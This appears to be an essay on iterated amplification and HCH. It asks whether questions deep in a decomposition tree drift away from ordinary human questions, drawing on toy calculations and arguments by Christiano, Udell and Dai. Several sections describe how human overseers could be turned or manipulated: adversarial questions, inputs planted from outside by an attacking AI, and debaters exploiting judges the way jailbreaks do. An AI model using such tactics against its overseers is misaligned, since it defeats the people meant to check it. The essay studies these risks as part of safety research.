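# Whether questions deep in an amplification tree drift away from what humans ordinarily answer

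## How a question changes as it is passed down the tree

Iterated amplification is a proposed way of training an AI system to answer questions that are too hard for any one person to answer, or even to check. A person splits the hard question into easier subquestions, passes these to copies of an AI model, and builds an answer from the replies. The model then learns to imitate the result, so the copies give better help next time and the person can take on a harder question. The original question, its subquestions, their subquestions, and so on form the amplification tree. A node is one question in the tree together with the person or model answering it, and its depth is the number of splits between it and the original question.

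The scheme is appealing largely because it uses human judgment at every node. That judgment has a track record on ordinary questions, the kinds that people already ask and answer. It may not have one six splits down, depending on what the questions look like by then.

### The training cycle and its limit

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the procedure in the most detail. It starts with a person, H, and an untrained model, X. H receives a question and writes a subquestion that would help answer it. X answers the subquestion, H reads the answer and writes another, and after a fixed number of rounds H gives a final answer. This step is called amplification, and H with several copies of X should do somewhat better than X alone. In the next step, distillation, X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers and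 learns to produce directly what H and the copies produced together. At first X's replies are noise, so X learns only what H can answer unaided. In later rounds H can use those simple answers to reach slightly harder ones, which X then learns. To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers.

Each round splits a question only once, so depth builds up inside X over successive rounds and nobody lays out a six-level tree. X can only help with questions it has been trained on. Christiano and colleagues therefore require the training questions to include every subquestion that comes up along the way, as well as the questions people care about, and they leave it to the system's designer to arrange this. Deep questions thus take up part of the training, and of the model's capacity, even if no one outside the tree would ever ask them.

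The 2018 experiments could not test how people cope with such questions. They covered five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and a hand-written algorithm split the questions instead of a person. The method worked well on these problems. The algorithm had to supply between 6,000 and 24,000 decompositions per task, while ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. But Christiano and colleagues say the results do not show whether humans can split up interesting real-world tasks.

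The idealised limit of the process is called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH*, first published in January 2016, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes a man called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if Hugh had the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of Hugh, who can consult a further copy, without end. Nobody could build this, since it needs unlimited copies of one person, each frozen in time while waiting for replies. It is a target for the trained model to approximate.

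Commenters under the post asked how such a recursion ends. One reply was that Hugh answers whatever he can and splits only what is too complicated, so the pieces eventually become small enough. Christiano conceded that if they do not, the definition no longer picks out a single system, and some of the systems that fit it may be bad. HCH therefore works only if people at every depth make the questions easier in some sense. A question can become easier without becoming more familiar, and much of the disagreement about deep questions comes from this difference.

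The training cycle came a little later than HCH. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano linked the idea to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that searches through possible moves to improve on a neural network's first guess, then trains the network to imitate the search. By 2025 the proposal seems to have become more a precursor to other work than an active research programme. *RLSR* (2025), a paper on training models with rewards they assign to themselves, cites it along with LADDER, a 2025 method of self-improvement through recursive problem decomposition. An undated forum post, *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?*, reports that Ought, the research organisation that did most to test the idea on people, had become largely inactive after its attempts failed. The post also notes that Ought insisted on pieces short enough to finish quickly, which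 amplification does not require. Language-model agents still build trees of the same shape when they give parts of a task to further copies, a common arrangement by 2026, though usually without a person at each node.

### One branch, five levels down

The laser eye surgery example comes from Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, a talk that opens with someone choosing between the operation and a pair of glasses. The first split below follows the talk closely. The other four are invented to show how the wording can change when each person sees only the question passed down to them.

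| Depth | The question as the person receives it | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Should I have laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses? | |
| 1 | How do surgery and glasses compare on appearance, cost and risk of complications? | Narrower, still something a friend might ask |
| 2 | How often does the surgery leave people with lasting dry eye? | A question for a doctor |
| 3 | Did the trial in document A exclude patients whose tear break-up time was under ten seconds? | The wording turns technical |
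| 4 | Does passage B state a rule or only a recommendation? | The context is gone; nothing mentions eyes |
| 5 | Someone must decide whether an unopened passage states a rule. Which part should they open first? | A question about how to answer questions |

The last two lines both have counterparts in published designs, though they may look contrived. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes pointers, which are labels that stand for a piece of text without showing it. A person who receives a pointer can open it or forward it unopened. Pointers let people with little time work on a whole book, but they also produce questions like the one at depth 4. The same document describes meta-execution, of which depth 5 is a mild version. In meta-execution, the person at a node is asked to work out what to do about a task hidden behind pointers, instead of being given the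 task itself. Even a single word may appear as its first letter plus a pointer to the remaining letters.

Context can disappear much sooner, after a single split from the top. In Ought's experiments, a judge had to pick the better of two answers about an article the judge had not read. The article was about a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier out of wood pulp and ice. The judge asked for the best argument in favour of one answer and then asked, "How strong is that argument?" A new judge received only that second question and the experts' replies to it.

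Other branches hardly drift at all. Christiano and colleagues sketch a three-level tree for comparing two designs of a public transit system, and its lowest questions include ones a city planner asks routinely, about average speeds, waiting times and the interest rate on the debt. Alongside them is an instruction to evaluate "our intrinsic time preferences", which is probably not part of a planner's usual work. Both this sketch and the eye-surgery branch are illustrations written by hand, so they can't show how often questions drift in a real tree.

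### Four kinds of strangeness

"Strange" covers at least four properties of a question, and they come apart.

An abstract question is one that has lost its particulars, such as "How strong is that argument?" or the question about time preferences. A person can nearly always answer such a question, but there are few cases where we can check whether the answer is any good.

A fragmentary question has lost its context. "Does passage B state a rule?" uses short words and needs no expertise, but the person answering cannot notice that the passage comes from the wrong trial, or that the distinction makes no difference to the patient's decision. People normally catch such errors by using common sense, which they cannot apply here without the missing context.

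A question can also be strange because nobody has asked it before. This is the weakest kind of strangeness, since new questions are easy to produce and are troubling only if no familiar method extends to them. Ought's taxonomy uses the example "What is 351 * 5019?" Perhaps no one had ever asked that exact question, but nobody would hesitate over it, because long multiplication covers it.

The remaining kind concerns where the text came from. A program might try many wordings and keep the one its reader rates highest. One of the variants of HCH that Christiano defines has this form, with a learning algorithm maximising a human's evaluation of its output. The chosen text may look odd or perfectly plain, but it was selected for its effect on a reader, which is rarely true of questions from a colleague's notebook. A commenter on Christiano's post imagined the extreme case, a "universal answer"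 that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer.

A question can have more than one of these properties, as it might if a search turned up an abstract fragment, but each property calls for different evidence. Evidence that people handle new sums correctly doesn't show that they can handle fragments, and people who handle fragments well may still fall for a message that a program has tuned to persuade them.

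### The question distribution at a given depth

The idea of drift can be made exact without much machinery. A question distribution says how probable each question is at a given place. Let D₀ be the distribution of ordinary questions, and let S(q′ | q) be the probability that a person who receives question q passes on q′, if we pick one of their subquestions at random. The distribution one level down is then

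D₁(q′) = Σ D₀(q) · S(q′ | q), summed over all questions q.

Applying the same splitting step to D₁ gives D₂, and applying it d times to D₀ gives the distribution at depth d. Drift is the change in this distribution, relative to D₀, as d grows. Drift compares whole distributions of questions, so one strange question at depth 6 does not establish it. Christiano's "query complexity" is a related but separate notion that counts the bits of selection needed to get a question out of a stated random process.

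The formula leaves out two things. First, a question that somebody answers directly has no subquestions, so it contributes nothing to the next level. Every question at depth 5 therefore has four ancestors below the top question that people chose not to answer directly, and this selection could make the distribution of questions unusual even if each split looks harmless. Second, the splitting step changes during training, because H reads X's answer to the first subquestion before writing the second, and X's answers keep improving.

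Nothing in the definition makes drift grow forever. In a toy calculation with invented numbers, a split turns an ordinary question into an unfamiliar one 20% of the time, and an unfamiliar question back into an ordinary one 10% of the time. Starting from only ordinary questions, the unfamiliar share is 20% at depth 1, 34% at depth 2 and 59% at depth 6, and it levels off at two-thirds. With the two rates swapped, it reaches 29% at depth 6 and levels off at one-third. Drift therefore depends on how often splitting makes ordinary questions unfamiliar and, just as much, on how often people turn unfamiliar questions back into ordinary ones, for example by splitting an odd question into a few things they can look up.

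### Why the bottom of the tree carries so much weight

Suppose every node down to depth 5 asks five subquestions. The levels, from the top, then hold 1, 5, 25, 125, 625, 3,125 and 15,625 nodes, for a total of 19,531. Depth 6 holds 80% of them, and the bottom two levels together hold 96%. (These figures and the other sums that follow are arithmetic, not results from a study.) In the toy example above, 59% of the questions at depth 6 were unfamiliar. The share for the whole tree is almost the same, 58%, because most of the questions are at depth 6.

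Real trees are less regular, because people answer some questions without splitting them. If only half the nodes below the top split, the expected total falls to about 811, with 60% still at depth 6. Wider trees have a larger share of their nodes at the bottom. One commenter asked Christiano what a tree of ten levels could do if each person had a day to think and could make ten queries. He guessed that it could do something roughly like going "from no calculus to general relativity", and added that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree has about 1.1 billion nodes, which would take one person roughly three million years to work through, and nine-tenths of them are on the bottom level.

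Deep nodes answer most of the questions in the tree, but their number doesn't measure their influence on the final answer. Ought points out that a mistake by the person at the top ruins the final answer outright, while a wrong reply from further down does damage only if those who use it don't check it carefully enough.

### Drift and scale

A large tree is risky because of its size, even if every question in it is as ordinary as the first. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, an essay on how much the person at each node should be allowed to see, notes that the more copies a problem uses, the higher the chance that one of them becomes corrupted, and that the corruption could then spread. If each node independently goes wrong once in 10,000 questions, a tree of 19,531 nodes has an 86% chance of containing at least one failure.

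The toy problems of 2018 come close to isolating the effect of scale. One task was to say where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle is applied many times. A question about 32 shuffles becomes two questions about 16, those become questions about 8, and so on, all in the same form. Christiano and colleagues still found that accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of recursion, because a correct answer at one level needs several correct answers from the level below.

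Drift changes the failure rate. If the rate stays at one in 10,000 for the upper levels but unfamiliar wording raises it to one in 1,000 at depth 6, the expected number of failures in the tree rises from about 2 to about 16. Anyone who had tested people only on ordinary questions would underestimate the failures by a factor of eight and have no warning of the error.

Repeating a question reduces independent slips but not systematic errors, which are mistakes the same person would make every time the question came up. With three copies at each node and a majority vote, a rate of one independent slip in 10,000 drops to about three in a hundred million. The vote doesn't remove systematic errors because all three copies make them. Unfamiliar questions are a natural place to look for systematic errors, but whether they produce more of them is an empirical question.

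We need to find out whether questions far down an amplification tree become abstract, fragmentary or otherwise strange, or whether splitting tends to make them familiar again. If they do become strange, we also need to find out whether most of the work ends up on questions where human judgment is least tested and easiest to exploit.

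## The case that deep questions leave the range of human experience

People have judged only the questions they have had time to think of, and a large enough tree would go well beyond those. In 2022 David Udell, then a doctoral student in philosophy, based an argument on this. He worried about questions that make the person reading them reconsider their goals so thoroughly that they stop answering in good faith. He called such questions adversarial, after adversarial examples in machine learning, which are inputs that mislead a model because they break a pattern in its training data.

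Udell illustrates the analogy with X-rays. Suppose a model learns to spot bone tumours from images that all came from one hospital's machine, which gives them a faint tint. The model may rely on small differences in the tint instead of on the bone. It then does well at that hospital but fails at another where the tint is different. Anyone who discovered this could also choose the diagnosis by altering the tint. Human judgment may similarly depend on features that past questions happened to share, and nobody has a list of those features.

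### From limited experience to a turned node

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People have tested their judgment only on the questions they have met so far.
2. A very large tree covers far more questions than that.
3. Natural selection shaped the human brain without making it secure against every possible input.
4. So somewhere in a large enough tree, a person meets a question that turns them against the task.

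A person turned at one node could do a lot of damage by sending deliberately misleading answers to the node above and looking for more questions that would turn others. Udell compares reading library books at random with reading the same number of books picked by someone trying to convert you. The picked books are much more likely to convert you. Each node also holds a copy of the same person, so a text that turns one copy will probably turn any other who reads it.

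### Three kinds of question that might turn a person

Udell's first class is convincing ideological arguments, which need not be sound. The ideologies of the last century show that speech and text can make some people abandon their goals and take on demanding new ones. Most of the texts he has in mind are as long as a manifesto, so few would fit if nodes exchanged messages of at most 280 characters. He isn't confident, though, that no short one exists. A commenter pointed out that a short message only has to lead its reader to ask questions whose answers continue the conversion. Udell still thinks this class is manageable if the designers choose a careful person, have them work in a professional frame of mind and warn them about arguments that put pressure on their values.

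Ideological arguments are a familiar kind of text that people encounter outside amplification trees. At most, their wording may be partly shaped by selection, since the pamphlets that spread tend to be the ones that persuade readers.

The second class is the credible threat. In Udell's example, a researcher at a node runs a theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs, to check whether his models of the world have bad consequences he has missed. The program returns a valid proof that unless he acts in a certain way, someone will simulate many copies of him up to this moment and torture those that refuse. He checks the proof and finds no mistake. Udell admits that nobody has yet met a convincing argument of this sort, but he thinks this shows only that such arguments are rare in the areas people have explored.

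This threat would be new, and the researcher would have no familiar way to respond. But it would be concrete and complete, since it works only if he fully understands it. It may also be more believable inside the tree than outside, because a person at a node really is one of many copies.

The third class generalises the other two and covers whatever an unconstrained computer search might find. Nearly all possible 280-character strings are gibberish, and most of the ideas expressed by the rest have never occurred to anyone. Udell thinks it plausible that some strings, perhaps even meaningless ones, would change a reader's goals, much as flashing lights can set off a seizure. A program running such a search could find one. This is the clearest case of text selected for its effect on a reader, at least if the program's score depends at all on what the reader does next.

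Udell's examples are dangerous because of their content or origin. None of the three classes depends on a question losing its context or particulars, although those losses were the most visible changes in the eye-surgery branch. A bare fragment such as "Does passage B state a rule or only a recommendation?" would be a poor way to deliver a threat or an ideology.

### How well the premises hold up

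The first premise is almost obviously true, but it matters only if people's judgment on old questions fails to carry over to new ones. Their judgment clearly does carry over when they multiply two numbers they have never multiplied before.

The second premise depends on the size of the tree. The ten-level tree that Christiano discussed has about 1.1 billion nodes. If each of the world's eight billion people faces one question a day, humanity faces that many in under four hours. For a very rough comparison with all of history, suppose 100 billion people have lived for 20,000 days each and faced ten questions a day. That makes 20 million billion questions, and a tree with ten subquestions per node would exceed this total at depth 17. HCH has unlimited depth, so it exceeds this total, but a tree small enough to run in practice might not. The questions in a large tree can also cover a narrow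 range of topics, since a billion questions about one transit system may all concern buses and budgets.

Humanity's record is less reassuring than its length suggests, because it pools the judgment of billions of people. An argument that persuades one reader in a million could have persuaded 8,000 of the people now alive without much effect on everyone else. If the person chosen for the tree is one of those 8,000, the same argument persuades every copy of that person who reads it.

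The third premise is hard to dispute as a claim about what exists, but it is less clear whether people have any protection against such inputs. In an earlier online discussion of adversarial examples for humans, one participant expected quick value judgments to go badly wrong outside present-day surroundings, but doubted that careful, explicit reasoning would, because people using it might notice that something was off. Another replied that explicit reasoning is often wrong in the short and medium run, and may eventually lead only a small fraction of people to the truth. Explicit reasoning probably has its own adversarial examples, in arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong.

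The argument's weakest step is from its premises to its conclusion. There are about 10⁴⁰¹ strings of 280 letters and spaces, so a tree of a billion nodes would contain almost none of them. Some of these strings are dangerous, but that doesn't mean a node will receive one. For that to happen, something in the tree must steer towards them.

"Turning" also covers cases that don't involve strange questions. The commenter who made the point about short messages also asked Udell to imagine a person who knows that writing "42" will save the world and that any other reply will doom it. When asked "What is the capital of France?", this person writes "42", and a faithful copy would do the same. The example is contrived, but it shows that a decent person can abandon a task even when the question is ordinary, for reasons that we might share.

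### Wider coverage without drift

Suppose that the chance of a question turning its reader is the same, p, at every depth. A tree of N nodes then contains at least one turned node with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ,

if the nodes fail independently. With p at one in a billion and N at 1.1 billion, this comes to 67%. Most of the failures would be on the bottom level, where most of the questions are, and someone who only counted failures by depth could easily mistake this for drift.

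Udell's premises therefore support the claim that more questions give more chances to meet a bad one, but drift requires p itself to rise with depth. He comes closest to arguing for this when he says that some regions of the space of questions are more hazardous than others and that some lines of inquiry are more likely to lead into them. This makes the risk depend on the subject. The risk would also depend on depth if splitting questions tended to lead towards the hazardous regions, but he gives no reason to think it does.

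### What people write and what programs find

Udell doesn't expect human thought to reach the worst regions. He argues that people have produced few texts that convert their readers, despite centuries of trying to persuade each other, so human thinking must be an inefficient way of finding such texts. This argument doesn't apply to computer searches, which can run through possibilities that no brain could. He advises staying within the range of human thought and keeping unconstrained searches out of the tree.

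The splitting probabilities support much of this. If people write all the subquestions, S(q′ | q) is practically zero for any string q′ that no person would write. A string that has no chance of appearing at any single step can't appear at any depth of the tree, so splitting by people alone will never reach most of those 10⁴⁰¹ strings.

People could still move far from ordinary questions through many small steps, each of which seems natural to the person taking it. That would be drift, but none of Udell's three classes depends on it. His inference from history is also weaker for such questions, because it relies on the same record of human thought that his argument treats as too limited. In a working system, trained models would answer most nodes. Their mistakes might not resemble human ones, so a real tree could produce text that no person would have written, even if nobody ran a search.

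### Rulebooks and refusals

Udell's main remedy is a rulebook for the person whose answers train the model. It would forbid unconstrained searches and tell the person to reply that they can't safely answer political or decision-theoretic questions. (Decision theory is the study of rational choice, including how to respond to threats.) The modified tree takes the same questions as the original and can give the same answers, plus this refusal. Udell accepts that this tree can do less. He thinks the rules don't have to anticipate every danger if they exclude areas broad enough to contain the dangers.

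He adds two safeguards: limits on how much text nodes can pass to each other, and extra nodes that read other nodes' work and remove any nodes that seem to have become corrupted. The extra nodes would roughly double the computation required. Udell reports Christiano's intuition that safeguards like these should become stronger relative to the hazards as the tree grows, because people design the safeguards deliberately while the tree encounters the hazards only by accident.

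A commenter objected that a tree that refuses political questions can't help moral and social progress keep up with technology, because such progress is bound to be political. Udell agreed. He thought people reason hopelessly badly about politics, so the first system should stick to the research that people are good at and help build a better system, which could take on politics later.

Questions about decision theory are harder to postpone, since an adversary, a competitor or a possible partner can force them on us. Udell said this worried him more, because the remaining work on AI alignment may need decision theory. He hoped to learn enough decision theory while avoiding its most dangerous parts, but he called this answer inadequate.

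The rulebook also works only if the model learns the rule in the right form. The commenter who gave the "42" example noted that a model trained on someone who always follows the rulebook may still break it when given a stronger reason to do so than any in its training. Udell conceded that amplification as a whole depends on good tools for inspecting what a model has learned.

The other weakness is that splitting a question makes refusals less reliable. A person has to recognise that a question is political to refuse it, and someone who receives only "How strong is that argument?" may not know whether the argument concerns wood pulp or a constitution. Refusals also add up, because if one question in 1,000 falls in a forbidden area, a tree of 19,531 nodes returns about 20 refusals, and the questions above them have to be answered without the missing answers.

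### Questions planted from outside

Keeping searches out of the tree doesn't help if someone else runs one. The commenter who raised the political objection also described an attacker, perhaps another AI system, that searches for a message that looks innocent when it enters the tree but leads someone deep in the tree to write the harmful question while working on it. Udell replied that he had assumed a world without AI-assisted adversaries who could reach the tree, and had considered only what might come up in the tree's own research.

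The objection makes his point about shallow waters much less reassuring, because the search happens elsewhere and only its result enters the tree. Depth also becomes useful to an attacker, because screening the original question won't reveal a danger that appears only after several splits. And since the attacker chooses the question at the top, the distribution at depth d no longer starts from D₀. Even if testing on ordinary questions showed no drift, it wouldn't rule out this kind of attack.

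### Philosophy and slow correction

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long worked on cryptography, decision theory and AI safety, holds a version of the position that doesn't depend on threats or hostile text. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai, discusses whether the philosophical competence of leading AI systems will lag dangerously behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science. In 2025 he raised a related concern with Geoffrey Irving, whose team at the UK's AI Security Institute had sketched a safety case for debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other, and a human or a model of a human judges. As in amplification, large claims are broken into smaller ones, and the sketch assumes that the human input on the smaller ones is good.

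Dai feared that the process would push the judges off distribution, towards questions unlike those they are known to handle well. This could happen gradually or suddenly, by accident or by a debater's design, and during training or in use. Unless they stop to do philosophy, a person facing a type of question they have never considered may give a confused answer, or a debater may use the question to manipulate them, much as users "jailbreak" chatbots into ignoring their rules.

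Dai regards philosophy as people's general method for handling unfamiliar questions, but thinks it is very slow and may be hard for machine learning to capture. He also thinks its results depend on where people start. Once people accept a bad philosophical argument, they are difficult to talk out of it. Western philosophy split into analytic and continental traditions, and even within the analytic tradition confident experts disagree and rarely change each other's minds. Dai hopes that people still make progress when left to themselves, but doubts that the process could withstand much pressure from a system optimising against it.

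An amplification tree looks poorly suited to this kind of correction. It supplies a lot of thinking, but it comes from copies of one person, each often working for a short time. Copies who share a mistaken starting point are unlikely to argue one another out of it, so the error is systematic.

Irving broadly agreed with the concern but thought it less likely to be decisive. His team was working on protocols that report uncertainty when a debate's questions differ too much from those people handle well. He also proposed formalising parts of a subject. People would check the definitions on questions they can judge reliably, and the system could then use code and proofs in place of some human answers. Dai replied that there is no quick way to become confident in a formalisation of a philosophical subject. He pointed to decision theory and to Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction rule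 that favours simpler hypotheses. In both, proposals that looked good at first turned out to have flaws.

Irving answered that imperfect theories can still be useful. Newtonian physics is useful even though it is wrong for very fast and very small things, and people began to see its limits long before they had relativity or quantum theory. Suppose AI systems discover a better theory, B, while people know only theory A. People may not be able to follow the case for B, but they may still follow an argument that a question lies outside the range where anyone has tested A. The systems would then leave that question unanswered, so people would lose some of what the systems could do but avoid a confident mistake.

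This works only if people can recognise the limits of A and can safely stop there. Dai objected that we can see existing theories fail on particular questions without being able to say exactly where they are reliable. Physicists can state the tested range of Newton's laws in speeds and lengths, but a theory of rational choice has no obvious units for stating such a range. On the second condition, Irving acknowledged that lacking theory B would be fatal if success in a contest between AI systems required it, though he thought there was a fair chance of avoiding that situation.

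A third participant doubted that all of this was a problem for debate. Some questions have answers that take a lot of work to find, and these arise in technical subjects too. Others have no correct answer apart from what people settle on after reflection, and the participant put questions of ethics and decision theory in this group. People could reflect badly and waste much of the future's value, but that would be a separate problem from whether debate works.

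Dai's argument gives a better reason than Udell's to expect drift with depth. In the transit example, a planner can compare two designs without deciding how much people's preference for sooner over later should count in its own right, because planners usually follow professional habit on this. In the tree, it becomes a separate question that somebody has to answer explicitly. Splitting may often produce such questions, since ordinary answers rest on assumptions that people seldom state. These questions would be abstract, and some would recur because many branches can depend on the same assumption. One systematic error could then affect all of those branches.

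## The case that splitting makes questions simpler and more common

Paul Christiano hoped that repeated splitting would make questions simple and common enough for people to answer safely. His argument, which he and his critics were discussing by April 2018, relies on the same subquestions coming up repeatedly. Udell expected instead that a large tree would reach questions nobody has explored. Designers can find recurring subquestions in advance and check how people answer them. However, one wrong answer to a recurring subquestion can cause errors in every branch that depends on it.

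### The hope about the simplest attack

The argument is about attacks, Christiano's word for messages that make a person stop behaving cooperatively. A cooperative person is honest, volunteers useful information and follows instructions. An attack can be written deliberately or arise by accident.

Suppose every question's complexity can be measured as a number. Let k₀ be the complexity at which questions become too simple to split further, and let kₐ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person. Christiano hopes that kₐ is larger than k₀. If it is, a group can split any question at or above kₐ until every piece is below kₐ and therefore too simple to be an attack. Corrupting the group then requires something more complex than the simplest attack on one person. A group whose members are themselves groups should be even harder to attack, and after enough rounds, the simplest attack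 might be too complex for anyone to find.

The hope requires the group to split a dangerous question without any one member reading all of it, which meta-execution is meant to make possible. It also requires that people answer the simplest questions safely and that a group of cooperative people itself act cooperatively. Christiano treats the last of these as an open problem. The claim that matters for depth is that each split produces strictly simpler pieces, and whether that is true depends on what "simple" means.

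### A random process for producing questions

To define complexity, Christiano imagines being asked to pick a question at random. He might type a random string, say 5% of the time, or think of an event in his life and ask about it. He might sort all possible questions into a hierarchy and flip coins to move down it. Most importantly, he might produce a random question and then pick at random one of the questions that come up in answering it. For concreteness, he assumes he does this half the time.

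Call the whole process µ, and let µ(Q) be the probability that it produces question Q. The complexity of Q is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

which comes out in bits if the logarithm is to base 2. A question that µ produces about once in a million draws has a complexity of 20 bits, and each further bit halves the probability. Difficulty plays no part in this. An unsolved problem that everyone has heard of can score low, while a trivial question about the third door in a particular hotel corridor scores high.

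Because µ includes some random typing, even gibberish gets a finite score. A particular string of 280 random letters and spaces scores more than 1,300 bits. Udell's extreme case, a meaningless string that changes its reader's goals, would therefore be very complex, unless a great many strings had the same effect.

The measure also works for a distribution of questions, η. η's complexity is the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) for any question Q. Christiano describes this informally as the log of the number of samples we would have to draw from µ to get one sample from η. Rejection sampling, a standard method that John von Neumann described in 1951, makes this exact. We draw a question from µ, keep it with a probability proportional to η(Q)/µ(Q), and draw again if we don't keep it. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (2023) points out that any question we keep follows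 η, and that to have a good chance of keeping one, we need a number of draws proportional to M, the largest value of that ratio. A distribution with a complexity of 20 bits thus takes about a million draws.

A single unusual question can make M enormous. Christiano therefore suggests that a smoothed version might be more useful, in which the bound only has to hold for some distribution within a small distance ε of η. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses this kind of approximation to sample answers from a language model. It caps the target distribution at M times the source, and the error is at most the probability above the cap plus a term for the risk of running out of draws. This approximation is sensible for a chatbot's answers, but in an amplification tree, the part above the cap may be what we most want to know about. With ε at one in 1,000, a tree of 19,531 nodes could contain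 about 20 questions that the smoothed measure leaves out.

### Counting a question's parents

Suppose somebody splits question Q and one of the pieces is Q′. Other questions may lead to Q′ as well. Call all the questions that do so its parents, Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and suppose that each parent has N subquestions. One way for µ to produce Q′ is to choose the subquestion method, which has probability ½, then draw one of the parents, and then pick Q′ from that parent's N subquestions. Adding this up over the parents gives

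µ(Q′) > Σµ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

The left side is larger because µ can also produce Q′ by its other methods.

Christiano's example is the subquestion "when did [a] happen?", where [a] stands for some event. It might come up in answering "was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?", "was [a] a consequence of the Spanish flu?", or many other questions. Each of these parent questions adds to the probability of the subquestion, which can end up more common than any of them.

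Q′ is simpler than a parent Q if Q has at most 1/(2N) of the total probability of all the parents of Q′, where N is the number of subquestions per parent. With 16 subquestions per parent, this means that someone who sees only Q′ has at most a one-in-32 chance of guessing that it came from Q. Christiano describes this as each subquestion having to throw out about five bits of information about the original question.

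The invented eye-surgery branch shows what throwing out information involves. "Did the trial in document A exclude patients whose tear break-up time was under ten seconds?" probably fails the condition because it reveals its origin: few people would ask it unless they were looking into dry eye. One level further down, "Does passage B state a rule or only a recommendation?" probably passes, since it could have come from a question about tax, building codes or chess. Losing context makes a question fragmentary, but it also makes it simple in Christiano's sense.

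Christiano and colleagues describe a similar process for questions about a long text, such as a hundred-page design document. They hope people can split such a question into pieces that depend on smaller and smaller parts of the text, until each piece needs only an isolated fact. Different questions about the same document can easily lead to the same fact. The sharing condition could therefore hold within one document, even if only people who had read the document would ask about that fact.

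Some parents can be more common than others. Suppose Q′ has one parent at 10 bits and a thousand others at 30 bits. The common parent alone keeps Q′ below 15 bits, so Q′ is at least 15 bits simpler than each of the rare parents, although it may be up to 5 bits more complex than the common one. A specialised question can therefore split into simple pieces as long as some everyday question splits into the same pieces.

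Christiano thinks the true situation is better than the bound suggests. Top-level questions vary, which effectively adds more possible parents. The other methods in µ may also produce Q′ directly. If a subquestion is much simpler than its parent, someone picking questions at random might well think of it before the parent.

### What the bound allows at each level

Christiano does not give the following figures, but they follow from his formula. With N = 16, a subquestion with a single parent has more than 1/32 of the parent's probability, so it can be up to 5 bits more complex. With m equally likely parents, the limit is 5 − log₂ m bits. This limit reaches zero at 32 parents, and with more than 32 the subquestion is certainly simpler than each parent.

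Christiano feels "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ queries not to contain an attack and "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰, and he isn't sure where in between attacks would appear. These numbers correspond to 26.6 and 99.7 bits, or about 10 and 38 words of typical English by the conversions in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. The eye-surgery questions are 10 to 16 words long, so they would be near the safer end.

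Now take a 20-bit question and assume the worst, that every subquestion below it has only one parent.

| Level below the starting question | Limit for one particular question | Limit for the whole question distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| 1 | 25 bits | 21 bits |
| 2 | 30 bits (past 10⁸) | 22 bits |
| 7 | 55 bits | 27 bits (past 10⁸) |
| 16 | 100 bits (past 10³⁰) | 36 bits |
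| 80 | 420 bits | 100 bits (past 10³⁰) |

Past these points the formula no longer guarantees anything, but the questions aren't necessarily dangerous. The formula gives only an upper limit, so a question with a limit of 30 bits may be at 12. Even a question that is actually at 30 bits is probably just unusual. Nobody could build all of level 16, which would hold about 18 billion billion questions, although a single branch could go that deep.

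The two columns grow at different rates because the 5 bits have two sources. One bit comes from the factor of ½, since µ uses the subquestion method only half the time. The other 4 bits come from picking one subquestion out of 16.

The distribution as a whole gains at most one bit of complexity per level. Suppose the question distribution η at some level has complexity k, so η(Q) is at most 2ᵏ times µ(Q) for every question Q. Applying the splitting step to both distributions preserves this bound. By definition, half of µ is the distribution produced by splitting questions drawn from µ. The distribution one level below η is therefore at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ times µ, so its complexity is at most k + 1. This is true however few parents the questions have and however many pieces people split them into.

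The single bit limits how far the question distribution can drift from µ at each level. The other 4 bits are there because each new level has 16 times as many questions, which makes any particular one that much harder to draw. If half the questions at level 7 were attacks, µ would produce one of them at least once in about 270 million draws on average. If only one of the 268 million questions at that level were an attack, µ might produce it only once in 2⁵⁵ draws. Most of the growth in the middle column therefore comes from the increasing number of questions, not from questions becoming strange.

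Sharing at some levels can also make up for its absence at others. A subquestion with 1,024 equally likely parents is at least 5 bits simpler than each of them, which is enough to offset the rise in the complexity limit from one split where the subquestion has a single parent. A branch could alternate between these two kinds of split indefinitely without its limit rising overall.

### A low score does not make a question familiar

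All these figures measure distance from µ, which differs from the distribution of ordinary questions because it includes deep subquestions by construction. Half of its draws are subquestions of other draws, half of those other draws are themselves subquestions, and so on. A quarter of all draws are therefore at least two levels down, and one in 64 is at least six levels down.

Suppose that trees on every topic tend to produce the same odd fragment about an unopened pointer, and that it makes up 1% of questions at depth 6. By Christiano's measure, it then scores less than 14 bits, even if nobody has ever asked it outside a tree. An ordinary question about where a neighbour's cat slept on Tuesday could easily score 30. The fragment is therefore far simpler by this measure, even though people have experience with questions like the one about the cat.

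The limit of one bit of drift per level also comes partly from the definition, since it follows from the ½ that Christiano chose for concreteness. If µ used the subquestion method nine times out of ten, the limit would be about 0.15 bits per level, and six levels would add less than one bit instead of six. The questions in each tree would be the same, but µ would contain more deep ones, with 53% of its draws at least six levels down.

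We therefore can't use the bound to determine whether deep questions move away from those that humans ordinarily answer. The change relative to D₀, the distribution of ordinary questions, has no limit. If people never ask Q′ outside a tree, D₀(Q′) is zero, and no sample of ordinary questions will include it, however large the sample is.

A low score means that a question will turn up if somebody draws enough questions from µ, and Christiano's argument depends only on this. People's judgment on an odd fragment may be untested today, but if the fragment is common in trees, designers can test that judgment before they rely on it.

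### Testing 100 million random queries

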